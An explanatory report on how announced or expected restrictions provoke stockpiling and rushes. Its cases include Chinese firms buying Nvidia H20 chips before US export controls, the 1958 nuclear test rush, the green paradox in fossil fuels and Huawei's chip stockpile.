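# Stockpiling and racing ahead of announced AI restrictions

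## How notice of a coming limit can speed up what it limits

In early 2025 the Chinese internet companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked the American chip designer Nvidia to ship them about one million H20 processors, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The H20 was still legal to sell in China, but the three companies had been preparing since 2024 in case Washington stopped the sales, according to people who spoke to Nikkei Asia for *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. By the time the US government restricted the chip in April, Nvidia had delivered several billion dollars' worth.

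An announcement effect is a change in behaviour that comes from expecting a rule, before the rule applies. In the H20 case, the companies brought forward purchases they would otherwise have made later. If buyers bring forward a year of purchases, much of what the government wanted to keep out has already got in by the day the limit applies. But expecting a rule can also make people obey it early, and it is not obvious beforehand which way a given industry will go.

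### Why governments limit AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built to train AI models (produce them from large amounts of data) and to run them afterwards, which is called inference. Both require computing power, or compute, and developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, need a great deal of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing power was equivalent to that of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022.

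Chips are a convenient point of control because so few companies can produce them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a manufacturer, has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips inside them, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips depend on. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need to run at full speed. Governments can also stop shipments of chips at a port, which they have little hope of doing with research papers or code.

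China makes its own AI chips, but they cannot yet replace American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training their models on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. The lack of a good alternative gives these developers more reason to stockpile, because they lose more when the supply stops.

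### How a US chip control comes about

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's place on the list, the reason for controlling it and the destination.

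A licence requirement is not a ban on paper. In practice it can come close to one. For countries under a US arms embargo, China among them, BIS has reviewed applications to export advanced chips under a "presumption of denial", and some lawyers say that this effectively bars the export. (In January 2026 BIS moved one group of chips, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review.)

BIS can also act fast. Most US agencies have to publish a proposed rule and collect comments on it before they can make it binding. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export controls from that procedure, though the President must still notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations. BIS issued its three main chip rules, one in October 2022 and two in October 2023, as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments.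 It did so partly "to avoid stockpiling of controlled items," according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. This suggests that BIS officials believe announcing limits in advance leads to stockpiling, but it doesn't measure the effect.

People may learn of a restriction before it is announced, even if it then takes effect quickly. BIS began work on the October 2022 rule that spring, and six other departments reviewed the chip rules in draft. BIS also consulted an advisory committee that includes industry representatives. In September 2022 the National Security Advisor spoke publicly about using export controls to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and BIS later told GAO that those remarks previewed the rule.

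A limit has at least three dates that matter: when people start to expect it, when the government announces it, and when it applies. The notice period ends on the day the limit applies, but its length depends on whether one counts from the announcement or from when the limit became widely expected. BIS released its October 2023 rules on the 17th of that month. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gave 17 November as the effective date of the rule on advanced chips, one month after the announcement. The H20 restriction came with no official notice. The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that exports to China required a licence, as NVIDIA (2025) stated in its quarterly results, and the company made this public only on 15 April. The notice period was several months if counted from when the big Chinese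 buyers began to prepare.

### What people do when they expect a limit

Stockpiling is the response BIS had in mind. Buyers acquire more of an input than they currently need because they may not be able to get it later. They gradually use up this stock, and what remains loses value over time. AI chips lose value quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts their lifecycle at typically only a few years.

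Instead of stockpiling, a developer may hurry to finish the output before the limit takes effect. Suppose a law will forbid training runs above a certain size from 1 January, and a company had planned such a run for the spring. It could start in September and finish by Christmas, completing the training that the law was supposed to prevent. A finished model does not wear out as chips do, so the company can use it for as long as it is worth running. The main drawback is whatever the company skipped to save time, which may well include testing.

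Many limits also exempt what already exists or is under way. Grandfathering exempts, temporarily or permanently, whatever existed before a cut-off date, and a savings clause lets transactions already under way finish under the old rules. Both give people a reason to have the minimum that qualifies in place before the date, such as a signed contract, a crate that has left the warehouse, or an early version of a model that the company intends to improve later. The activity brought forward can be tiny even when the exemption lasts for years. A count of goods shipped or models released before the date can therefore badly understate how much the rush benefited those who joined it.

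Advance compliance is the opposite response, in which firms obey the expected rule, or leave the activity, before they have to. *Announcing Climate Policy* (Smulders, Tsur and Zemel, 2010) describes both responses to a coming pollution rule. Polluters may start cleaning up and collecting credits at once, partly because spreading the work over several years costs less than cramming it into a short period. Or they may hurry to burn the dirty fuel they have in stock while they are still allowed to. In the paper's model of a carbon tax, the announcement leads to more fuel being burned before the tax begins (the "green paradox"), even when nobody knows when it will start. That result depends on how households save ahead of a tax, so it applies only loosely to chips, but the distinction between the two responses applies well.

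### The buyer's rule

A short calculation shows when buying early is worthwhile. In this example, a buyer will need a chip some months from now. If the chip is available then, the buyer gains a surplus s, which is the chip's value in use minus its price. Buying early adds a cost h for storage and for the ageing of an idle chip. With probability p, the limit arrives before the chip is needed and cuts off the supply completely.

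A buyer who buys early ends up with s − h whatever the government does. A buyer who waits gets s if the limit stays away and nothing if it comes, which averages out at (1 − p) × s. Buying early is better when

s − h > (1 − p) × s

and subtracting s from both sides and rearranging leaves

p > h/s.

The buyer compares a certain cost, h, with the possible loss of the surplus, s, and buys early if the chance of a limit is above h/s. In an illustrative example, not based on any real chip, the price is 100, the value in use is 160, and buying early adds 15 in costs. The surplus is 60, so the threshold is 15/60, or 25 percent. A buyer who puts the chance of a limit at 40 percent should buy now, and one who puts it at 10 percent should wait.

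Real limits leak, however. BIS has had to tighten its rules to reduce chip smuggling, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) recounts, and a buyer who can turn to smugglers or resellers loses less when the official supply ends. Say that a grey market offers the same chip at a premium of 40. The buyer then pays 140 for something worth 160 and keeps a surplus of 20, so the loss avoided by buying early is 40 instead of 60. The threshold rises to 15/40, or 37.5 percent. (Above a premium of 60 the buyer would rather go without, and the loss is back at 60.)

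The average surplus from each choice, with the same illustrative numbers, looks like this:

| Chance of the limit | Buy early | Wait, no grey market | Wait, grey market at a premium of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 54 | 56 |
| 25% | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| 37.5% | 45 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 50% | 45 | 30 | 40 |

Legal substitutes, like the grey market, reduce what a buyer loses when a restriction takes effect. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that domestic chips or cloud services could partly replace the H20 for small and midsize models, but that running large models could become much harder. If he is right, companies with large models have more to lose, so they have a lower threshold for stockpiling and would probably be among the first to buy.

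The cost h also grows with time, which limits how far ahead anyone should buy. If the 15 in the example covers six months of waiting, each month costs 2.5, and after 24 months the cost equals the whole surplus of 60. Even a buyer who is certain of the limit then has no reason to buy chips for needs more than two years off. For a company that can use the chips the day they arrive, h is close to zero, so even a small chance of a limit will lead it to buy early.

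### What follows for rumours, small risks and short notice

The buyer's rule depends on p, which is a belief, so it can apply without an official announcement. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that the H20 curb "was widely anticipated across the industry" and that every major Chinese technology company had stocked up. Past limits are enough to create such a belief. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States introduced its controls on AI chips in October 2022 and strengthened them in October 2023 and December 2024. In 2023, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg relayed press reports that updates would follow at least once a year. A buyer who has seen two rounds of controls does not need a leak to expect another. BIS can keep the next rule's date and details secret, but it probably cannot do much about the general expectation that a rule is coming.

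People can rush ahead of an announced limit that never takes effect. On 13 May 2025, BIS said it would withdraw a worldwide chip rule due to apply two days later, as the same law firm reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Anyone who had bought early because of that rule had paid h, the cost of buying early, for nothing. *Green expectations*, a study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, estimates that the US Senate's failed 2010 effort to pass a climate bill may have raised carbon dioxide emissions by over 12 million tons while the bill was pending.

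Even an unlikely threat can move trade if goods are cheap to store. Before China joined the World Trade Organization, the United States had to renew the country's normal tariff rates every year, and a failed renewal would have meant much higher tariffs. In *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024) found that imports rose in the months before each decision and fell after renewal. They estimated that traders put the chance of non-renewal at only about 3.2 percent a year.

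The buyer's rule can explain this. If a failed vote would add 30 to the cost of a good priced at 100, a 3.2 percent chance of failure adds a little under 1 to the expected cost, and an importer of durable goods may well be able to store them for a few weeks for less than that. Goods that keep well should then show the strongest rush, and in the economists' data they did. However, they also found that the expected size of the tariff increase drove all of the early buying, while uncertainty about the increase reduced it. This suggests that an unlikely threat should produce a smaller rush than a certain one with the same average cost.

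Stockpiling is also easier to identify in the tariff case than under chip controls. Because the tariffs never rose, the slump after each vote shows that importers had bought goods early that they would otherwise have bought in the following months. When a limit does apply, sales collapse whether or not buyers stockpiled, so the slump isn't evidence that they did. It is also hard to say how many of the early purchases would have happened anyway. Nikkei Asia noted that the H20 orders came during a surge in Chinese demand for computing power, after the success of the AI developer DeepSeek.

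The same calculation applies to complying early. Suppose a firm can adapt its products gradually at a cost of 30, or in a hurry at a cost of 100 if the limit catches it unprepared (these numbers are also illustrative). Starting now is cheaper on average when the chance of the limit is above 30 percent (30/100). At 40 percent, a company with these costs and those of the chip buyer above would both stockpile chips and begin to adapt. Some firms may stay out of the market altogether. Alessandria and colleagues conclude that the cost of stockpiling made it less attractive for new firms to enter a market under threat of tariffs.

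Finally, supply limits how much buyers can stockpile. Suppliers can deliver only what they have in stock or can make within the notice period, and AI chips come from a handful of plants whose output other customers also want. NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the licence requirement stopped it, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Short notice therefore works well against stockpiling. It also works against hurried training runs, which need weeks or months of computing. It does much less to stop people from seeking protected status, because they can sign a contract in an afternoon.

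## Rushes before earlier limits, from nuclear tests to coal

In 1958 the United States rushed to test nuclear weapons in the ten weeks between announcing a suspension of tests and starting it. President Dwight Eisenhower announced on 22 August that the country would suspend its tests for twelve months, and possibly longer. The suspension began on 31 October. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 40 tests between those two dates, more than the country had carried out in any full year before 1958.

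### The test moratorium of 1958

The weapons laboratories had expected a halt to testing for some time. American and Soviet officials were already discussing one, and public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive at George Washington University.

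American weapons officials believed that a moratorium, above all one without an end date, could seriously slow their work. Meade (2022), in *Hardtack I*, a short history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recounts that Eisenhower reluctantly allowed a series of 35 tests, which officials hoped would supply enough data to keep development going. The series ended four days before the announcement, so part of the rush was over before the official notice period began. The Department of Energy's list gives this sequence for the year:

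| Dates in 1958 | US tests |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 April | 2 |
| 28 April to 18 August, mostly in the Pacific | 35 |
| *22 August: Eisenhower announces the halt* | |
| 27 August to 6 September, South Atlantic | 3 |
| 12 to 29 September, Nevada | 8 |
| 5 to 30 October, Nevada | 29 |

On 22 October alone the laboratories carried out four tests, and they fitted eleven into the last five days before the halt.

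Most of these late tests were small. Of the 37 in Nevada, 29 released less energy than a thousand tons of TNT (one kiloton), and 18 were safety experiments, which check that a weapon will not produce a nuclear explosion by accident. All 37 together released about 46 kilotons. A single Pacific test in June, code-named Oak, released 8.9 megatons, almost 200 times as much. Ten weeks was probably too short to prepare a test that large. That autumn, Time magazine reported that the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full-scale test, and nobody would have exploded a device like Oak in Nevada anyway. The large tests of 1958 took place because officials had prepared them while a halt was still only a possibility.

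The United States carried out 32 nuclear tests in 1957, 77 in 1958 and none in 1959 or 1960. At the 1957 pace, it would have carried out 45 fewer tests in 1958 and 64 more over the next two years, so the rush made up for roughly 70 percent of the tests lost to the halt. This estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Testing had already increased from 18 tests in 1956 to 32 in 1957, so some of the 45 extra tests would probably have happened in 1958 anyway. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the burst partly to laboratories rushing as many types of device as possible to the test range, and partly to the arms race, which was then at full speed. The estimate also counts a safety check the same as a hydrogen bomb test.

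The Soviet Union carried out about 36 tests in 1958. It halted testing in March and resumed in the autumn, and Time reported that Western monitors detected four explosions in a single week. Moscow radio said that the country had been "forced to resume." American experts were certain that Soviet planners had begun preparing the new series before finishing the previous one. They based this on how long American preparations took, which is weak evidence about Soviet ones. If they were right, though, the March halt disrupted the Soviet programme little, because it fell between two series. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, after the American suspension had begun.

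The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 with a very large series of tests, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. In 1962 the United States carried out a record 96 tests, not counting two joint tests with Britain. The Nuclear Weapon Archive links that record partly to the prospect of a permanent ban on tests in the atmosphere. The two countries signed such a ban in August 1963. Because the treaty left underground testing legal, any rush before it would have been to test in the atmosphere. The United States still carried out 45 tests in 1964.

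### Landowners and woodpeckers

Some limits take effect after an event instead of on a set date. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the south-eastern United States, nests in old pines. Once the birds settle on a property, the Endangered Species Act forbids the owner to damage their habitat, which can rule out logging. An owner can avoid this restriction by felling the pines before they are old enough to attract woodpeckers.

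Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, looked for this behaviour in North Carolina. They used data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots to compare plots near woodpecker colonies with plots farther away, whose owners had less reason to worry. Owners of plots closer to the birds were more likely to log them and cut the trees at a younger age.

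Landowners near woodpeckers may differ from others in ways that also affect logging, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would give. It is still better than the evidence on nuclear tests in one respect, because the researchers in North Carolina could compare owners who faced a high risk of restrictions with owners who faced a low risk at the same time. For the 1958 tests, there was no comparable country in the same arms race without a moratorium.

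This kind of rush also does lasting damage. A new pine takes decades to grow old enough for the birds, so habitat that an owner clears early stays lost even if the government later drops the rule.

### Gun sales after Sandy Hook

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Barack Obama called for stricter federal gun laws, and gun sales rose steeply. *Firearms and Accidental Deaths* (Levine and McKnight, 2017) used background checks to estimate that Americans bought about 3 million more guns than they otherwise would have. In April 2013 the Senate voted down the main proposals.

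The main bill against semi-automatic weapons would have banned the sale of many models but let people keep those they already owned. This exemption, known as grandfathering, gave people a clear reason to buy before a ban.

Levine and McKnight found in death records that accidental shooting deaths increased at the same time as sales, and increased more in the states where sales had jumped more. They attribute about 60 additional accidental deaths to the surge, including around 20 of children, or roughly one death for every 50,000 extra guns.

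Background checks measure gun sales only approximately, and the shooting may have led some people to buy a gun for protection, whatever they expected from Congress. Some owners probably also took out guns they already had, since Google searches about cleaning guns increased. The comparison between states makes a coincidence less likely, but it can't separate the desire for protection from the fear of a new law. It does show that a rush can do harm even when the feared law never passes.

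### The green paradox

Economists have worked out the theory of such rushes most fully for coal, oil and gas. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that many climate policies could increase emissions in the short term, because they give owners of fossil fuels a reason to sell sooner. He called this the green paradox.

The argument starts with a mine owner who can either sell a ton of coal now and earn interest on the money, or leave the coal in the ground to sell later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the profit on the coal will grow at least as fast as the interest. When many owners make this comparison, sales adjust until the profit per ton rises at the interest rate, and then no owner gains by selling a ton earlier or later.

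Suppose a government announces a coal tax that will begin in several years. Owners will earn less per ton once the tax begins, so they sell more coal beforehand. The extra supply lowers the price, users burn more coal, and emissions rise until the tax begins. After that, less coal is left and sales fall.

An invented example with three equal periods makes the size of the shift visible. Owners have 150 tons in all, digging costs nothing, and interest is zero. The price in each period is 120 minus the number of tons sold in it. Without a tax, owners sell 50 tons in each period at a price of 70. The government then announces a tax of 30 per ton, starting in the second period. Owners will shift their sales until a ton earns the same in every period after tax:

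120 − q₁ = 90 − q₂ = 90 − q₃

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the tons sold in each period, and they must add up to 150. The solution is q₁ = 70 and q₂ = q₃ = 40. Sales in the first period rise by 40 percent, from 50 to 70, and the price falls from 70 to 50.

If the same tax applied from the first period, owners would go back to selling 50 tons in each, because no period would be better for selling than another. The rush in this example comes entirely from the difference in tax between periods.

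Governments also postpone rules that they have announced. Australia planned an emissions trading scheme for 2010, then delayed it until after 2012 and finally replaced it with a carbon tax from July 2012. Jus and Meier (2012), in *Announcing is Bad, Delaying is Worse*, proved that in Sinn's setting such a delay speeds up extraction overall: by any given date, owners have taken more out of the ground in total than if the government had announced the later start from the beginning. The invented example gives the same result:

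| Policy | Tons sold, period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total by end of period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Tax from period 2, on time | 70 | 40 | 40 | 110 |
| Tax from period 3, announced at the start | 60 | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Tax announced for period 2, then delayed to period 3 | 70 | 55 | 25 | 125 |

Owners sell extra coal in the first period because they expect the tax in the second. When the government postpones the tax, they sell untaxed coal in the second period too. They have less coal left by then, so they sell 55 tons instead of 60, but this 5-ton drop doesn't make up for the extra 10 tons they sold in the first period.

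The example assumes that all the coal is eventually mined in every row of the table. Jus and Meier note that if digging gets more expensive as a mine empties, some coal may stay underground for good, and a delay can then increase the total amount extracted as well as the speed of extraction. They conclude that, within this theory, the only policy that slows extraction is one that begins at once and becomes laxer over time. Few governments would propose that, and the result depends on owners who plan far ahead, believe what the government tells them and can dig faster when they want to.

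### How a rush can arise without scarcity

Smulders, Tsur and Zemel found that announcing a carbon tax can also raise emissions before it begins, even if the stock of fuel is not limited and mine owners do not change their plans. Households expect the tax to make energy more expensive and leave them able to afford less, so they save more beforehand to soften the drop. Those savings fund machines and buildings, which need fuel to run.

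In Sinn's explanation, fuel gets cheaper after the announcement because owners sell more of it. In the household explanation, people burn more because they own more equipment, even if fuel does not get cheaper. A study that looks for falling coal prices can therefore test Sinn's explanation, but it provides little evidence about the household one.

### The Acid Rain Program as a test

In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (2012), Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf ran what they believed was the first test of Sinn's idea against data. They used the US Acid Rain Program, which capped power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas released by burning coal that contains sulphur. President George H. W. Bush's administration proposed the cap in summer 1989, and Bush signed it into law on 15 November 1990. It took effect on 1 January 1995 for 263 generating units, most of them old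 and dirty, and in 2000 for most others. The first group of plants had more than four years' notice.

If Sinn is right, coal should have become cheaper in those years, and the plants should have burned more of it. They should also have moved towards coal with more sulphur, because the owners of high-sulphur mines had the most to lose.

The economists found that coal plants bought on the spot market (for prompt delivery, outside long-term contracts) cost 9 percent less in 1990 to 1992 than in the previous three years. The discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40 percent. Di Maria and colleagues also cite an earlier study, which found that coal companies' share prices fell when Bush presented the proposal.

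This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares prices before and after, without a comparison group of coal sellers unaffected by the law. Prices fell by 14 cents per million British thermal units, a unit of heat. That was smaller than the changes in two earlier years in the same estimates, a rise of about 17 cents from 1987 to 1988 and a fall of about 19 cents the year after. The discount on high-sulphur coal could also have widened because power companies wanted cleaner coal before the cap arrived, even if no mine sold more high-sulphur coal.

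For the amount of coal burned, the study had a proper comparison group in newer plants, which already had to meet federal standards. The plants due to come under the cap in 1995 were in the same states but had faced no federal limits on sulphur, and they had room to respond to cheap coal. If the announcement had set off a rush, these plants should have increased their coal use relative to the newer ones between 1991 and 1994, but on average they did not.

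Plants that bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market did increase their purchases, by roughly 14 to 17 percent relative to the other plants due for early regulation. They were best placed to benefit from a lower price. Most American power plants were tied to prices and quantities agreed long before, under contracts that ran for about ten years on average.

The plants began complying about four years before the cap by buying cleaner coal rather than dirtier coal. Their spot purchases became cleaner from 1991, and their deliveries as a whole had too by 1993. The sulphur content of spot purchases fell most at plants in states whose regulators wanted to approve compliance plans in advance. Several companies also renegotiated their long-term contracts to get lower-sulphur coal.

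*Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014), the published version of the study, reported the same pattern. It concluded that the mechanism might be at work, but that market conditions and other regulations had largely prevented the rise in emissions.

Di Maria and colleagues suggest several reasons why lower coal prices did little to increase the amount that plants burned. Most plants nearly always ran close to full capacity, so they could hardly burn more. Four years was too short to justify enlarging a power plant, especially an old one approaching retirement. State and local rules also pushed some companies to comply early. These obstacles may not exist elsewhere, and the economists warn that countries with fast-growing energy demand and no strict climate policy of their own would be much more able to use the cheap fuel.

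Other studies have found the price effect even when the limit had no clear date. Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues (2024), in *Financing and the Green Paradox*, cite work by Norman and Schlenker on the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but died in the Senate. Oil futures prices fell when a prediction market gave the bill a better chance of passing. This is consistent with sellers expecting to sell their oil sooner, but buyers expecting to need less oil would also have pushed prices down.

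### When investors pull out early

Sinn's argument concerns people who already own something and want to sell it in time, but an announcement also affects people who have not yet invested. A company considering a new coal plant needs decades of sales to justify the cost, so it may decide not to build if a strict climate policy could force the plant to close early. Economists call this the divestment effect, and it lowers emissions before the policy begins.

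In *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies*, Bauer and colleagues (2018) put both effects into two models of the world's energy system and economy. For a wide range of future policies, they found that expecting a policy reduced carbon dioxide emissions on balance in the years before it started. In the models, investors began to withdraw from coal power ten years ahead. Fossil fuel owners sold faster, as Sinn predicted, but this effect was small under reasonable assumptions.

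These results come from models in which investors expect the policy and plan for it. Real investors had seen climate bills fail and might doubt the next one. Still, investment in new plants is easier to study in these models than in the Acid Rain Program, because that programme gave too little notice, and its plants were already too old, for such investment to matter much.

### What decides between a rush and a retreat

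Whether people rush before a limit depends largely on whether they already have what they need to act. A rush is more likely when they hold a durable stock that is ready to sell or use, such as coal in an open mine, mature pines or guns on a shop shelf. In 1958 the laboratories had devices they could test, and the results would stay useful throughout the halt. These people had already paid most of their costs, so hurrying added little expense, and even a moderate chance of a limit was enough to justify it under the buyer's rule.

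An expected limit tends to deter companies from making new long-lived investments. Suppose a power plant costs 100 to build and earns 10 a year after running costs. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself in ten years. A company that expects to have to close the plant in eight years would get back only 80, so it does not build. With 15 years of notice, it would get back 150 and might well build. If the plant already exists, the 100 is spent whatever the company does, so the company keeps the plant running until the last permitted day.

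A single announcement can therefore produce both responses in one industry, as mine owners try to sell faster while power companies stop building. Whether emissions rise depends on how much more coal existing plants can burn, which was very little in the American case.

The length of the notice also matters. People with a ready stock can act within weeks, as the laboratories did in Nevada. Investors respond more slowly, because plants already started are expensive to abandon and the savings come from plants a company never begins. A few months of notice would give owners of a stock time to sell some of it but leave investors little time to change course.

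One exception concerns exactly the type of investment that should favour retreat. Albuquerque and colleagues studied polluting companies that need to borrow for a large project. If lenders will charge such companies more once a climate law passes, the companies benefit from borrowing and spending before then. Spending early also makes a company more likely to finish the project, since it has less left to finance at the higher rate. The company then pollutes more after the law than it would have without the threat. In their model, this happens only if the higher interest depends on the law. If borrowing will become more expensive anyway, a greater chance of regulation makes the company invest less in advance.

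Their evidence from American companies is mixed. The Waxman-Markey bill would have given free emission permits to manufacturers whose energy use was above a 5 percent threshold. Companies below the threshold would have had to pay for permits, and they increased their investment in the first quarter of 2010. The economists interpret this as companies investing early because of the threat of limits. But the bill's chances also began to fade that quarter, so some companies may have invested because they had stopped worrying about it.

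The economists also compared companies before and after the Paris climate agreement of December 2015. After the agreement, heavy emitters' investment fell relative to other companies' investment, by about 1.1 percentage points of their assets. They take this as a sign that the heavy emitters had already made their investments, but divestment could equally explain it. The heavy emitters' emissions also rose relative to the others' in the following years, which is better evidence of a rush because it is hard to explain if they were divesting.

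Albuquerque and colleagues also model a regulator who becomes more likely to impose the rule after seeing polluters invest heavily. An industry that expects regulation therefore invests early, which helps bring about the regulation it expected. The same industry could have thought regulation less likely, invested less and faced a lower risk of it. Both outcomes are stable in the model, and a change in companies' expectations can be enough to move the industry from one to the other.

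## Huawei and the first AI chip controls, 2019 to 2023

Huawei, a Chinese maker of smartphones and telephone network equipment, began stockpiling chips long before the US government cut off its supply. The company had been on a US trade blacklist for 16 months when its main chip manufacturer had to stop deliveries in September 2020. Huawei's stockpile is easier to measure than most because the company publishes the value of its inventories every year.

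### The restrictions on Huawei

Huawei had already seen the United States impose similar sanctions on ZTE, another Chinese maker of network equipment, in 2018. That December, Canadian police arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou. Huawei started buying up chips soon after the arrest, according to a Nikkei report relayed in CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020).

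In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may supply only with a licence. Within days it issued a temporary general licence that let American companies keep servicing Huawei networks and phones already in use. The licence was initially for 90 days and was extended several times before it lapsed in August 2020. It gave Huawei's customers time to adjust, but it did not cover parts for new products, so it did little to help Huawei build a stockpile.

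The listing left a large gap because its rule on American suppliers did not cover TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei designs many of its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and TSMC made nearly all of them. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department moved to close the gap. Fortune (2020) reported that any chipmaker outside the United States would need a licence to sell to Huawei if it used American technology at any stage of production, which included TSMC because it used American equipment.

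A savings clause in the new rule gave manufacturers 120 days to deliver custom chips that Huawei had ordered before the rule was announced on 15 May, according to Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won't Last Long* (2020). Asia Economy's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* relayed reports that Huawei had placed urgent orders with TSMC and other manufacturers before the announcement, including one for about half a year's supply that TSMC would have had to deliver within the 120 days.

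Huawei could still buy ready-made chips from other designers. The head of its Honor phone brand told Caixin in May that the company would work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer, although analysts thought MediaTek's chips were at least a year behind HiSilicon's. Huawei soon lost this option too. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* mentions a second tightening of the US measures in August. A Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the ban on ready-made chips finally crippled Huawei's smartphone business.

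### The size of the stockpile

The figures below are in billions of yuan. The 2017 figure comes from Global Times' *Huawei's raw material stockpile spending triples since 2017* (2020), and the others come from Huawei's *Annual Report 2019* and *Annual Report 2020* (2021).

| End of year | Raw materials | Finished goods | All inventories and contract costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19 | | |
| 2018 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 96.5 |
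| 2019 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 167.4 |
| 2020 | 89.2 | 34.4 | 167.7 |

Huawei's inventory was worth 167.4 billion yuan at the end of 2019. Some news outlets reported this as money spent on stockpiling, but it includes finished phones and half-built equipment. Raw materials, which include chips and other parts, are a better measure of stockpiling. Huawei's stock of these kept growing in 2020, while it ran down its finished goods and its total inventory hardly changed.

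Huawei held 89 billion yuan of raw materials at the end of 2020. If they had grown only as fast as its revenue after 2018, it would have held about 44 billion. The difference of about 45 billion yuan, or roughly $7 billion, is a rough estimate of the stockpile. It may be too low, because raw materials had already nearly doubled during 2018 and some of that increase could have been stockpiling after the ZTE sanctions. It may also be too high, because when a phone can't be finished for lack of one chip, its screen and battery stay in the warehouse and count as raw materials, even though nobody meant to stockpile them.

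A company that buys early has to guess which parts it will still be able to combine later, and Huawei's accounts contain some evidence of this problem. Huawei wrote down 3.8 billion yuan of inventory in 2019 and 11.3 billion in 2020, up from almost nothing in 2018, because some parts and half-finished goods might no longer be usable in production. Over the same two years it set aside another 15.7 billion yuan for expected losses on contracts with suppliers, bringing the total to about 31 billion yuan. Huawei would have incurred part of that cost without stockpiling, since it had signed some of the contracts in the normal course of business.

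Stockpiling also used up cash. Barrett (2021), in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, blamed it for a 61.5 percent fall in Huawei's cash flow in 2020, to $5.4 billion. The accounts suggest that much of the fall came from paying for earlier purchases. Huawei's total inventories barely grew that year, but the amount it owed suppliers fell from 142 billion yuan to 79 billion, so some of the money probably paid for goods that had arrived in 2019.

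### How long the chips lasted

Estimates of how long the stock would last differed widely. In June 2020 analysts told Caixin that Huawei's extra orders of custom chips would last until the end of that year. The Nikkei report put its stock of key American chips at up to two years' supply. In March 2021 Huawei's rotating chairman, Ken Hu, also claimed two years' supply, according to Cha's *Announcement of Huawei 2020 Annual Report*. But Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint told Barrett at the same time that the chips would run out in the first half of 2021.

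These claims may be less contradictory than they look, because Huawei needed different chips for different products. Shah was discussing the smartphone business. Huawei had a much larger reserve of chips for 5G base stations, the radio equipment in mobile networks. According to Bloomberg's sources, TSMC began increasing output of Huawei's main base-station chip in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the deadline. The orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated worldwide demand. Huawei told Chinese network operators that it had enough components to keep building base stations through 2021 and beyond.

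Base-station chips were also better to store than phone chips. Sheng Linghai, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Caixin that operators replace base stations less often than people replace phones. A phone chip can fall behind its competitors within months. The holding cost h in the buyer's rule was therefore lower for base-station chips, so it made sense to buy them further ahead. Huawei still ran short of some lesser components and had to use local substitutes that could increase the stations' electricity use. It promised to compensate the operators for part of the extra cost.

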